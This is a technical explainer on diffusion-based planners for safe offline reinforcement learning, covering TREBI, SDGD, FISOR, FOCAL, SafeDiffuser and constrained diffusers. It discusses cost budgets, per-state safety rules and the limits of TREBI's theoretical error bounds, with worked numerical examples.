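As n grows, the share of trajectories over budget approaches zero, and the softened target approaches the original solution. But the share stays above zero for any finite n, so even with perfect estimates the softened target doesn't satisfy the per-trajectory constraint with probability one. The theoretical guarantee applies only to the hard cut-off, which the planner doesn't use for guidance.

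The penalty is also weakest when a trajectory only slightly exceeds the budget. With n = 1 and a budget of 5, a trajectory with a cost of 5.1 loses only 0.1 from its return, so it is almost as attractive as one with a cost of 5. An operator who cannot accept even a slight breach should give the planner a somewhat lower budget than the real one.

### The planning loop

When it runs, TREBI repeats the following procedure, with z as the remaining budget.

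1. Set z to the operator's budget b.
2. Observe the current state s and fill several blank plans with random noise.
3. Predict the cost of each noisy plan. If it is at most z, set g = α∇R. If it is more, set g = α(∇R − n∇C).
4. Calculate the mean μ with the denoising network, and draw a slightly less noisy plan from a normal distribution with mean μ + Σⁱg and variance Σⁱ.
5. Replace the first state of the plan with s. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no noise is left.
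6. Among the plans whose predicted cost fits z, pick the one with the highest predicted return.
7. Execute its first action and observe the cost c. Set z to (z − c)/γ and go back to step 2.

Step 3 chooses between the two gradients at each noise level. While a plan's predicted cost is above z, the cost gradient moves it towards lower cost. Once the prediction is z or below, only the return gradient guides the plan. If that raises the predicted cost above z again, the cost gradient is used again. The first comparison uses a plan that is almost pure noise, so its predicted cost has little to do with the finished plan's cost.

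Step 5 makes the plan start at the agent's current state. Image editors use the same technique, called inpainting, to fill in a missing part of a picture without changing the rest. Because neighbouring time steps influence each other during denoising, the second state adjusts to the fixed first state, the third adjusts to the second, and so on.

Step 6 appears in the paper's appendix but not in its formal statement of the algorithm. It rejects many of the over-budget plans that the soft penalty allows. In the example at a budget of 5 with n = 1, about one plan in 28 is C, and step 6 rejects it if its cost estimate is accurate. The paper doesn't state how many plans TREBI samples or what it does when none fits the budget. A sensible fallback would be the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

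This selection also makes the planner greedier than α alone would make it. If the planner samples four plans in the same example, at least one is B about 98 per cent of the time, and the planner then picks B. The ideal distribution would choose B only 67 per cent of the time. The divergence from the data rises from 0.48 to about 1.12 with α unchanged, so sampling more plans has a similar effect to raising α. It also makes it more likely that a plan whose cost is underestimated passes the check and is chosen for its return.

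In step 7, the agent discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one. Replanning corrects for anything that went differently from the prediction and lets the agent subtract the actual cost from the remaining budget. Lin and colleagues replanned after every step in their main tests, which takes a lot of computation.

### Settings and ablations

Generating a plan for the whole run would be too slow for long tasks, so TREBI plans a fixed number of steps ahead. These are the settings that Lin and colleagues used:

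| Task | Steps planned | Steps in a run | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 128 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 32 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 32 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Car driving in a circle | 32 | 500 | 100 |
| Ball moving to a goal | 32 | 250 | 100 |
| Advertising | 128 | One advertiser's day | 1,000 |

Lin and colleagues set α to 0.1 throughout. Janner and colleagues mostly used the same value for Diffuser, but they lowered it to 0.0001 for Hopper with medium-expert data and recommend about 0.001 for the four-step plans in the HalfCheetah tasks. The best α seems to depend on the dataset and the plan length as well as the budget. Hopper with medium-expert data is one of the datasets on which TREBI did worse at low budgets, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether a smaller α would have helped.

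With α = 0.1 and n = 100, each unit over budget multiplies a trajectory's weight by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so the target distribution has an almost hard cut-off at the budget. During sampling, the cost gradient is weighted 100 times as heavily as the return gradient whenever a plan is over budget, so return has little effect on the plan until the predicted cost is back within the limit.

Lin and colleagues varied the plan length and n on Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pole upright while avoiding a range of unsafe angles. Longer plans gave higher returns and better compliance with the budget. Raising n also improved both at the lower values. They don't explain the gain in return, which is a little surprising because one would normally expect a stricter penalty to reduce return. At n = 10,000, both return and compliance got worse, which they attribute to the loss of smoothness.

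A small calculation shows how an extreme n can do harm. Suppose a plan has one adjustable feature, such as speed, and each unit of it adds one unit of cost. The budget is 10 and the plan's cost is 10.5. In a denoising step with a variance of 0.01 and α = 0.1, the penalty shifts the feature down by 0.01 × 0.1 × n:

| n | Shift | Cost after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.5 |
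| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 |

With n at 100, the plan takes several denoising steps to get back within budget, and with n at 1,000 it takes one. With n at 10,000, the plan's speed drops to almost zero. This may put the plan far from anything in the records, where the denoising network and the predictors are both unreliable, and the remaining denoising steps may not be enough to repair it.

The right n therefore depends on the units of cost, the noise schedule and the slope of the cost predictor, so a value that works for one task gives little guidance for the next. Pendulum also provides little evidence about how plan length affects the longer tasks, because a plan covers 64 per cent of a Pendulum run but about 3 per cent of a run in Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d.

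### What the cost of a short plan includes

Because the plans are short, it matters a great deal whether the cost predictor covers only the planned steps or everything up to the end of the run. Lin and colleagues' paper supports both readings. The formal constraint compares the remaining budget with the cost of the remaining trajectory, which suggests the whole run. The appendix also suggests this, because it refers to "value estimation" by the Monte Carlo method, which usually means learning from totals to the end of a run. But the same passage describes the target as the cumulative cost of a trajectory sampled from the data, and TREBI's generated trajectories are only 32 or 128 steps long.

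Diffuser's settings are weak evidence for the longer estimate, though they don't settle how TREBI estimates cost. Diffuser's return predictor uses a discount factor of 0.997, which lowers the weight of the last reward in a 32-step plan by only about 9 per cent. Such a mild discount makes more sense if the predictor includes rewards from well beyond the end of the plan.

If the estimate covers only the planned steps, a short plan can pass the check even when the whole run is on course to exceed the budget. In the task with the circling car, each step outside the safe zone has a cost of 1, so a 32-step plan can cost at most 32. The largest budget in that task was 150, so with accurate predictions, no plan could fail the check until the car had accumulated a cost of more than 118. Until then, the planner would only maximise return.

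Even after the check takes effect, each plan may use the entire remaining budget within its own 32 steps. If the agent always spreads the remaining budget evenly over the plan and replans after every step, it uses 1/32 of what remains at each step. Half the budget is gone after 22 steps, and only about 4 per cent is left after 100. In a run of 500 steps, the agent therefore has almost nothing left for the last 400, and it will exceed its budget if any later cost is unavoidable.

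In the advertising trial, the same kind of check would be too strict instead of too lenient. The budget there is negative and represents the sales still needed. Early in the day, the next 128 successful bids may bring in far less than the day's target, so the plan would count as a violation even if the advertiser were well on track to meet it. The planner would then favor plans with more sales, even if they did worse on its actual objective.

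An estimate that covers the rest of the run avoids these problems, but the predictor has to estimate what comes after the planned steps from what happened in the records. In the earlier example of two trajectories that meet halfway, the first half of C has a cost of 4, and in the records a second half with a cost of 8 always followed it. The predictor would therefore estimate a total of 12 and reject this first half at a budget of 10. A check on the first half alone would accept it, and the agent could then continue with the second half of B at a cost of 1, for a total of 5.

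The true cost of finishing will instead be higher than the estimate if the recorded agents became cautious after a certain point and the planner doesn't.

Implementers of this type of planner should decide explicitly which estimate to use. If the predictor covers only the plan, the simplest correction is to give each plan a share of the remaining budget in proportion to its length. For the circling car with a budget of 150, the first plan would get 150 × 32/500, or 9.6. This works when costs arise evenly, but it is too strict when they come in bursts. A more flexible option is to add the plan's predicted cost to the lowest possible cost of finishing from its last state, which Brahmanage and Kumar's critic estimates. The plan would then pass only if the sum fits the remaining budget.

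Results from 2026 suggest that TREBI often fails at tight budgets. Chen and colleagues ran it on all 38 DSRL tasks with a budget of 10, and its average cost was within the limit on 15 of them. Its normalised cost averaged 1.94 across all the tasks and was 2.11 on the circling car, where Lin and colleagues' main tests had used five fixed budgets from 30 to 150. A 32-step plan can cost more than 10 in that task, so if Chen and colleagues used plans of similar length, even a check on the planned steps alone would have applied from the start. They blame the cost predictor, whose estimates for noisy plans determine when TREBI switches from one gradient to the other.

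## Making a diffusion planner respect the cost limit more reliably

Chen and colleagues tested cost predictors like TREBI's on several DSRL tasks by computing the Pearson correlation between predicted and true cumulative cost. This correlation is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It was low and unstable across tasks.

Even a well-trained predictor can have a low correlation, because noise destroys information about the finished plan. At the noisiest levels, the best possible predictor would predict almost the same cost for every plan. Nor is a high correlation enough for safety. If a predictor always underestimates cost by the same amount, its correlation is 1, but plans that exceed the budget can still pass.

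The four-trajectory example shows another problem, which remains even with the best possible predictor. Suppose a noisy plan could equally well have come from B or from D. B is three times as common in the records, so the plan is B with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25. Its expected cost is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 30 = 11.25. With a budget of 12, the plan passes the check, and TREBI then follows the return gradient alone, which leads towards D.

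### Giving the limit to the denoiser

Chen and colleagues' planner, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), gives the cost limit to the denoising network as an extra input and uses no cost predictor during denoising. The network learns what noisy versions of trajectories within that limit look like. In the example, training never pairs D with a limit of 12, so the network would turn the ambiguous plan into B when given that limit.

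SDGD strengthens the effect of the limit with classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022. As *CODA* (2026) explains, training hides the condition at random in some examples, so a single network learns to denoise both with and without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two. In terms of the score, which is the gradient of the log probability of a noisy plan, the formula is

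s_safe = (1 + w) s(τⁱ, b) − w s(τⁱ, ∅),

where b is the limit, ∅ means that the network receives no limit, and w sets the strength. If one entry of the score is 2 with the limit and 1.5 without it, w = 2 gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. Chen and colleagues also print a version with weights of w and 1 − w, in which the same effect needs a setting one higher. Anyone who copies their settings should check which version the code uses.

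Bayes' rule shows what the exaggeration does. The log probability of a noisy plan given that its finished cost is within the limit equals

log p(τⁱ) + log P(C ≤ b | τⁱ) − log P(C ≤ b).

The last term doesn't depend on the plan, so its gradient is zero. The difference between the two scores is therefore the gradient of log P(C ≤ b | τⁱ), and

s_safe = ∇ log p(τⁱ) + (1 + w) ∇ log P(C ≤ b | τⁱ).

The network therefore contains a kind of cost classifier, which estimates the chance that the finished plan will fit the limit. That chance varies smoothly while the plan is noisy, whereas TREBI compares a single predicted cost with the budget and changes gradient at the boundary. The plan that could be B or D has a 0.75 chance of fitting. Its weight relative to a plan that is certain to fit is 0.75² = 0.56 at w = 1 and 0.75⁹ = 0.08 at w = 8, so a high w steers away from plans whose cost is still uncertain.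 A high w also makes the samples less varied, which *CODA* describes as a general drawback of stronger guidance.

If each training trajectory is labelled with its own cost, the network learns what trajectories with a cost of exactly 12 look like, and the planner has the same weakness as the early decision transformers. For the network to learn about costs up to 12, a designer can instead label trajectories with limits drawn at random from the whole range and discard every pair in which the trajectory's cost exceeds the limit. At a limit of 12, A, B and C then keep their recorded proportions of 44, 33 and 22 per cent. Drawing each limit between the trajectory's own cost and the maximum would change the proportions to 37, 33 and 30 per cent, because the labels of costlier trajectories would be concentrated in a narrower range.

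### When the return gradient raises cost

Conditioning takes care of the limit but not of return, so SDGD adds a gradient from a learned return predictor R̂:

s = s_safe + α∇R̂(τⁱ).

This predictor also takes noisy plans as input, so it makes errors. In many datasets return and cost rise together, so these errors can do more than lower the return, which would be their main effect if the two were unrelated. Suppose one more unit of speed adds 2 to a plan's return and 3 to its cost, while one more unit of smoothness adds 1 to the return and subtracts 1 from the cost. The return gradient over speed and smoothness is then (2, 1). A step of 0.1 along it raises speed by 0.2 and smoothness by 0.1, so cost rises by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Over many denoising steps, these changes can push a plan out of the region the conditioned denoiser would have chosen.

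Chen and colleagues' remedy is Feasible Trajectory Relabeling, which changes the labels used to train the return predictor. The agent executes only the first f steps of a plan before it replans. A cost in those steps is final, while a later plan may still avoid a cost further ahead. If a recorded stretch has any cost in its first f steps, the method subtracts a penalty K from its return:

R̂(τ) = R(τ) − K if the first f steps have a total cost above 0, and R(τ) otherwise.

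In the example above, if the penalty lowers the slope for speed from 2 to 0, the same guidance step changes only smoothness, and cost falls by 0.1.

K has to be large enough that the best stretch with an early cost ranks below the worst stretch without one. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards per step in the data, and L the number of steps in a plan. A plan that earned r at every step would have a return of

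r(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴸ⁻¹) = r(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ).

The condition is therefore

r_max(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) − K < r_min(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ),

which gives

K > (r_max − r_min)(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, plans of 32 steps and γ = 0.99, K must exceed about 27.5.

This derivation ensures that the labels are in the right order, but guidance follows the slope of the predictor. Two stretches that both have an early cost receive the same penalty, so the one with the higher raw return still gets the higher label. The penalty can only help where the predictor has smoothed the jump between penalised and unpenalised plans into a slope.

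The penalty also doesn't depend on the budget, which only the conditioned denoiser receives. Every step the agent executes comes from the first f steps of some plan, so the return gradient discourages any cost, even when the operator has allowed 30. The gradient and the denoiser can therefore conflict when the budget is large, and Chen and colleagues did find that larger values of f made the planner more conservative. The budget still has some effect, since returns rose when they relaxed the limit from 10 to 30. Without relabelling, stronger return guidance raised returns but pushed costs over the limit.

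### A comparison between two samplers

Proposition 1 in the SDGD paper describes how much relabelling helps. It compares plans that start from the same noise and use the same random draws, one with guidance from raw returns and the other with guidance from relabelled returns. The main assumption concerns alignment. Along the path that the plan would take with no return guidance, moving towards an early cost must on balance also raise total cost. Formally, the inner product of the two gradients, added up over the denoising process, must be at least some Γ > 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with at least the same probability,

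C(relabelled) ≤ C(raw) − ηKΓ + e,

where η is the effective strength of the return guidance and e bounds the error of a first-order approximation.

The budget does not appear in this inequality. Suppose the plan guided by raw returns costs 30, ηKΓ is 8 and e is 1. The relabelled plan then costs at most 23, but that is still nearly twice a budget of 12. If ηKΓ is smaller than e, the proposition does not guarantee any improvement. Raising K cannot strengthen the bound indefinitely, because a larger penalty disturbs the sampling more and makes the first-order approximation less accurate.

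The alignment assumption can also fail in ordinary situations. If a ship can cross a restricted area now at a cost of 1, or wait and have to cross a busier one at a cost of 5, avoiding the early cost raises the total. Relabelling would then push the plan toward the higher total cost.

### Swapping and removing the two kinds of guidance

The case for SDGD therefore rests on its experiments. Chen and colleagues first removed each kind of guidance in turn. Without the return gradient, returns fell; without the cost condition, the planner broke the limit. They then swapped the roles, so that return became the condition and cost supplied the gradient. The swapped version broke the limit on every task they tried, including these four:

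| Task | Swapped: return | Swapped: cost | SDGD: return | SDGD: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons, level 1 | 0.06 | 2.01 | −0.04 | 0.63 |
| Car pressing buttons, level 2 | 0.02 | 1.11 | −0.05 | 0.62 |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 0.18 | 1.92 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Running car | 2.18 | 3.84 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

This is more direct evidence against cost gradients than the correlations are, although the swap also changes how the planner treats return. The running car's return of 2.18 is more than twice the best in the records, so return conditioning had evidently stopped keeping the car close to recorded behaviour. SDGD's results on the button tasks are less impressive than they look from their costs alone, because a negative return there is lower than that of the worst recorded run.

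The last ablation varied both strengths on MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Each cell gives normalised return, then normalised cost:

| Strength of the return gradient (α) | Cost condition w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 0.49, 0.78 | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.18 |
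| 0.08 | 0.51, 1.84 | 0.46, 0.87 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.21 |

Fifteen of the 16 settings stayed within the limit, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of robustness, and for safety that is fair. But under the same limit, the planner's cost ranged from 11 to 184 per cent of that limit, and in 11 settings it was less than half. The limit the operator sets is thus only one of three numbers that determine the planner's cost, and a designer who cannot run the policy has to guess the other two. With w at 8, stronger return guidance even lowered the return, from 0.43 to 0.31.

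SDGD kept its average cost within the limit on 36 of 38 DSRL tasks, the best result in its comparison. Conditioning the denoiser looks like a better starting point than a cost gradient for a planner that has to follow a budget, but it doesn't guarantee that a finished plan will stay within that budget. The system still has to check the chosen plan and keep a running total of the actual cost.

### Rules that hold at every state

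Other researchers have made diffusion models safer by changing the constraint. Their methods require every state to be safe, instead of limiting a total.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, present FISOR, which generates one action at a time and takes no budget. It relies on a function v(s) that is above zero in any state that breaks the safety rule and at or below zero elsewhere. The value of a state is the worst violation still to come under the most careful policy:

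V(s) = min over policies of max over t of v(sₜ).

If V(s) is at most zero, some policy can stay safe from s indefinitely. Zheng and colleagues prefer this value to an expected total cost because a total of non-negative costs is zero only in perfectly safe states, so the slightest overestimate makes a safe state look unsafe. V can be clearly negative in safe states, so a small overestimate need not make them look unsafe. When they used the total cost instead, the running car's return dropped from 0.73 to −0.33.

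FISOR estimates V from the records and then trains a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions, multiplying each action's noise-prediction error by a weight. In a state that can still be kept safe, the weight is zero if the action makes a violation unavoidable. Otherwise it grows exponentially with the action's advantage (how much its return exceeds the state's estimated value). In a state where a violation is already unavoidable, actions that make it less severe get more weight. Zheng and colleagues prove that a model trained this way samples from the reweighted distribution, so denoising needs neither guidance nor a predictor for noisy inputs. When the policy runs, it samples 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated violation.

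FISOR's average cost stayed within the limit, which was 5 or 10, on all 26 DSRL tasks, while TREBI's did so on five. FISOR needed its instructions for states where a violation is already unavoidable. Without them, its normalised cost on one button task rose from 0.58 to 6.53. FISOR did worse in later tests by Chen and colleagues. With a limit of 10, it was safe on 27 of 38 tasks, and its cost was 8 to 16 times the limit on four circling tasks that were not among the original 26.

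Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keep FISOR's value function but replace the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random code into an action in one pass. Their method, FOCAL, sets v to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, so V runs from −1 upwards. The value then controls how widely the random codes vary:

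spread = −V(s), but never below a set minimum or above 1.

At V = −1, where no violation is reachable, the codes have their full spread. At V = −0.4 their spread is 0.4, which keeps the actions closer to the most typical ones in the records. FOCAL discards candidates it predicts to be unsafe and picks the remaining one with the highest estimated return. On a task of driving a car to a goal, three fixed spreads gave normalised costs between 1.36 and 1.63, while the adaptive spread gave 0.80. But a narrow spread is not safer in itself. For the running drone, the widest fixed spread gave a cost of 0.80 and the narrowest gave 1.33.

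FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks tested, and it ran more than ten times as fast as FISOR. On the harder version of the goal task, its average cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs, so at least one of the three policies must have exceeded the limit. Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL doesn't guarantee safety in individual states, since its value function classifies some unsafe actions as safe.

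### Correcting the plan while it forms

FISOR and FOCAL learn their rule from recorded costs. If a designer can write the rule as a formula, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, a planner can enforce it directly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, do this with control barrier functions, a tool from control theory. Let d(x) be a safety margin that is negative when a planned state x breaks the rule. At each denoising step, their program chooses the change u closest to the one the denoiser proposes, subject to

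∇d(x) · u + κd(x) ≥ 0.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, so d(x) = x − 2, and κ is 0.5. A noisy plan puts the robot at the wall, where d is −2, so the rule requires a move of at least 1 metre away. If the denoiser proposes 0.3 metres, the program uses 1 metre instead. The next step requires at least 0.5 metres, so the violation halves each time. For a planned position 6 metres away, the rule allows a move of up to 2 metres towards the wall.

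A planned state that becomes safe early in denoising can no longer cross an obstacle, even if the best route lies on the other side. Xiao and colleagues call the places where states get stuck this way local traps. They offer two variants of their method that start with a loose safety rule and tighten it as the noise disappears. Their theorems cover the generated plan, so the robot's safety also depends on whether it can follow that plan. They also tried guiding a maze planner with the gradient of a safety classifier, but found that this harmed the denoising and gave no safety guarantee.

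*SafeDiffuser* solves an optimisation problem at every denoising step. In *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025) found that this made each step about 75 times slower than in plain Diffuser in a simple maze. They compare three alternatives. The projected method moves each partly denoised plan to the nearest one that satisfies the rule. The primal-dual method subtracts a multiple λ of the violation's gradient and raises λ for as long as the violation lasts, so unlike TREBI it doesn't need a fixed penalty chosen in advance. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the squared violation, which makes the correction more stable.

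For robots, Zhang and colleagues apply a barrier rule between neighbouring states of the plan:

d(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) d(current state).

With κ = 0.2, a robot with a margin of 10 metres must keep at least 8 after the next step and 6.4 after the one following. They tested the methods on two simulated robots with limits on how fast a joint may turn, and measured the total violation both in the plans and in operation:

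| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| Diffuser with the constraint as a condition | 1.06 | 1.38 | 8.02 | 1.00 |
| Projected | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The projected method's plans had no violations, but the robots still broke the rule when they carried them out. A separate network infers the action that leads from one planned state to the next, and a guarantee about the plan doesn't cover that network's errors. The conditioning row is also relevant to SDGD, although the task differs from following a cost budget. Conditioning removed more than half of the planned violation for the hopper but almost none for the swimmer, which supports treating a condition as an influence on the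 plan rather than a limit.

Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas in *D-SafeMPC*. They guide the denoising with barrier functions and use a conventional controller to correct the plan at every step. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in simulation and in a test on a physical robot arm.

### A budget that the agent may spend

None of these per-state rules can replace a budget. In the four-trajectory example, a rule that forbids any cost allows only trajectory A, which has a return of 2. An operator with a budget of 5, 12 or 30 could have had a return of 4, 6 or 8, respectively.

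Loosening the rule doesn't solve this. Suppose the budget is 5 and there are two ten-step runs. The first has a cost of 3 in one step and 0 in the others, and the second has a cost of 1 in every step, for a total of 10. A per-step limit of at least 1 but less than 3 rejects the first run, which is within budget, and accepts the second, which costs twice the budget. A limit of 3 or more accepts both, and a limit below 1 rejects both. No per-step limit gives the right answer, because the rule ignores the cost the agent has already accumulated.

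Tracking the remaining budget z, as Brahmanage and Kumar do, supplies that information. In every state, z must then stay at or above zero. A barrier rule on z can be stricter than necessary, however. With κ = 0.2 and 10 units left, the agent may use at most 2 units in the next step and, if it uses both, at most 1.6 in the one after. It may not incur a cost of 5 in a single step, even though 5 units would remain. Setting κ to 1 removes this restriction and requires only that z not fall below zero.

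The methods of Zhang and colleagues could also constrain a plan's total cost, since their formulation allows any differentiable function of the trajectory, but their experiments do not test this. This seems a promising way to enforce a budget when the cost, such as energy use, has a known formula. If a network has to estimate the cost, the planner must again compute cost gradients on noisy plans.

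A per-state rule is still the better choice when nothing can make up for a violation. A robot arm that works beside people should not have an allowance of collisions, and no operator could sensibly choose one. A per-state rule also suits limits that apply at every moment, such as a maximum speed. Zheng and colleagues tried three cost limits in three tasks and found that most methods with an average constraint were highly sensitive to the choice, and that a lower limit sometimes led to a higher cost. Setting a near-zero budget for such a method is therefore a poor substitute for a rule against violations.

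Many applications need both kinds of constraint. For example, a delivery robot must never hit anyone and must finish its round on one battery. A planner could receive the energy budget as a condition and correct each plan for obstacles while generating it. Detours around obstacles use extra energy, so after the last correction the planner should check that the plan still fits the remaining budget.

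## How far estimated rewards and costs can be trusted

Checking a plan against the remaining budget works only if the plan's estimated cost is accurate. Lin and colleagues bound the errors in TREBI's estimated returns and costs in Lemma 4.2 and Proposition 4.3. These bounds tighten as the data grows, but they don't cover several errors that a planner makes in practice. When outcomes are random, more than a quarter of real runs can exceed the budget even if the cost bound holds.

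### The two bounds

The analysis uses three versions of the environment's dynamics. The real dynamics T are the true probabilities of each next state. The recorded dynamics T̂ are the proportions in the data. The planned dynamics T_q are implied by the planned distribution q, which may make a favourable next state more common than it is in the data.

Let π be the policy derived from q. Lemma 4.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

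|J_q(π) − J_T(π)| ≤ 2R_m/(1 − γ) × [ (1 − γᴸ⁺¹)√(Lε/2) + E Σ γᵗ C_T/√N(sₜ, aₜ) ]

and that, for every feasible trajectory τ,

|C(τ) − Ĉ(τ)| ≤ Σ γᵗ C_c/√N(sₜ, aₜ).

Both sums run from t = 0 to t = L, and the symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J_q(π) | Expected return according to the plan |
| J_T(π) | Expected return of π in the real environment |
| R_m | Largest size of the reward in one step |
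| γ | Discount factor |
| L | Number of the last step, so a run has L + 1 steps |
| ε | Divergence limit |
| E | Average over runs of π under the recorded dynamics |
| N(s, a) | How often the data contains action a in state s |
| C_T, C_c | Constants that depend on δ and on how much next states and costs vary |
| C(τ), Ĉ(τ) | Real cost of τ, and its cost according to the data |
| δ | Chance of drawing a dataset too unrepresentative for the bounds to hold |

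The part of the return bound containing ε accounts for the mismatch between planned and recorded dynamics, and it vanishes in deterministic environments. The part containing N accounts for the difference between recorded and real dynamics.

Proposition 4.3 applies the lemma to π*, the policy derived from the ideal distribution for a budget b. For any policy π whose trajectory distribution respects both the budget and the divergence limit,

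J_T(π*) ≥ J_T(π) − 4R_m/(1 − γ) × [ (1 − γᴸ⁺¹)√(Lε/2) + E Σ γᵗ C_T/√N(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E again averages over runs of π. Every trajectory generated from the ideal distribution satisfies

C(τ) ≤ b + Σ γᵗ C_c/√N(sₜ, aₜ).

Unlike SDGD's proposition, this one compares cost with the budget itself. But the probability 1 − δ refers to the dataset. With δ = 0.05, there is a 5 per cent chance that the data is misleading enough to break the bounds. This does not measure the share of runs that exceed the budget.

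### Steps of the proof

The mismatch term is derived from the divergence limit. A trajectory's probability is the product of its action and transition probabilities, so KL(q‖p) splits into a sum of divergences over the steps. The transitions' part of this sum is at most ε. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least 2d², where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The squared distances over L transitions therefore add up to at most ε/2, and the distances themselves to at most √(Lε/2). With L = 50 and ε = 0.01, the total is at most 0.5, an average of 0.01 per step.

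After two runs diverge, one may earn R_m at each step while the other earns −R_m. The mismatch term is the total distance multiplied by the largest possible difference in total reward over a whole run.

Lin and colleagues assume that the recorded probabilities of the next state are within C_T/√N of the real ones, where N is the number of visits. Quadrupling the visits therefore halves this bound. The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because a wrong transition at step t can affect every later reward, and the total discounted weight of those rewards is at most γᵗ/(1 − γ).

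The cost bound is easier to derive because it compares the estimated and true costs of the same trajectory. The states and actions are fixed, so only the cost of each step can be wrong, by at most C_c/√N under a similar assumption. Adding these errors gives the bound. It has no term for the dynamics, so it does not cover cases where the agent departs from the planned trajectory.

### What the bounds amount to in numbers

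Take a run of 51 steps without discounting, and let C_c be 0.5. If every state-action pair has the same number of visits, the cost bound gives:

| Visits to each pair | Error per step | Error over the run | Limit to plan with if the real budget is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.55 | 9.45 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12.75 | None |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25.50 | None |

With 100 visits, an operator could subtract the possible error from the budget and plan with a limit of 9.45, which leaves trajectories A and B in the four-trajectory example. With four visits, the possible error is larger than the budget. The paper gives no value for C_c, and the 0.5 assumed here is rather low. For a single pair whose recorded costs vary between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a C_c of about 1.36 at 95 per cent confidence.

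If cost follows a fixed rule, such as 1 for every step outside a safe zone, a single visit is enough to learn it exactly, so the error term is zero. The term therefore measures noise in the recorded costs rather than uncertainty about where an action will lead.

The return bound is much weaker. Returns lie between −R_m and R_m times the discounted number of steps, so two returns can never differ by more than

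2R_m(1 − γᴸ⁺¹)/(1 − γ).

The mismatch term is this trivial bound multiplied by √(Lε/2), so it is informative only if √(Lε/2) is below 1, or equivalently if ε is below 2/L. The coverage condition, P ≥ e^(−ε), then requires more than e^(−2/L) of the recorded behaviour to be within budget, which is about 96 per cent at L = 50 and 99.8 per cent at L = 1,000. In a random environment, the return bound is therefore informative only when the recorded agents already met the budget in nearly every run. Lin and colleagues don't do this calculation, but it follows from their two results.

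The visit counts must also be high. If all pairs have the same count N, the count term beats the trivial bound only when C_T/√N is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and C_T = 0.5, every pair needs more than 2,500 visits, even in a deterministic environment. At γ = 1, the printed factor 1/(1 − γ) is infinite. Counting the steps that remain after each error instead fixes this, but the bound is still loose.

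### One error term for two policies

The proof of Proposition 4.3 uses the lemma twice. It replaces the real return of π* with its planned return, compares the planned returns of π* and π, and then replaces the planned return of π with its real return. Each replacement introduces an error, and the proof uses the same error term for both, calculated from the visit counts along runs of π.

The printed bound uses π's error for π* as well, which isn't valid in general because π* may visit different states and actions. Suppose π takes actions that appear 10,000 times each in the data, while π* takes more rewarding actions that appear four times each. With C_T = 0.5, the error per step is 0.005 for π and 0.25 for π*. The printed bound gives a total of 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, but the correct total is 0.005 + 0.25 = 0.255.

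The simplest correction is to add the two policies' own error terms. The result depends on how well the data covers π*, and a search for high returns may well lead to rarely recorded actions. Lin and colleagues also derive a version that uses the behaviour policy's visit counts and would work for both policies. But it adds another term in ε, and at γ = 0.99 and L = 50 this term alone exceeds the trivial bound unless ε is below about one millionth.

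### Continuous states, learned networks and a finite penalty

In the theory, N(s, a) counts how many times an exact state-action pair occurs in the data. A robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous measurements, so almost every recorded pair occurs only once, and most pairs in a newly generated plan don't occur in the data. The assumption about sampling errors doesn't apply to those missing pairs, and the formula divides by zero because N is zero.

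Grouping similar states and actions helps little. A robot with 17 state measurements and 6 motor commands has 23 numbers per step. Splitting each number's range in half gives 2²³ groups, about 8.4 million, so a million recorded steps would average 0.12 visits per group. Such broad groups would also mix very different situations. A useful bound would need a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly costs and transitions change between nearby states.

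TREBI estimates the cost of a plan with a neural network, not by counting visits. The network's error depends on its design and training as well as on the amount of nearby data. If the network underestimates the cost of a chosen plan by e, the plan can exceed the budget by e. The lemma doesn't bound e, because Lin and colleagues assume that the recorded costs can be modelled accurately.

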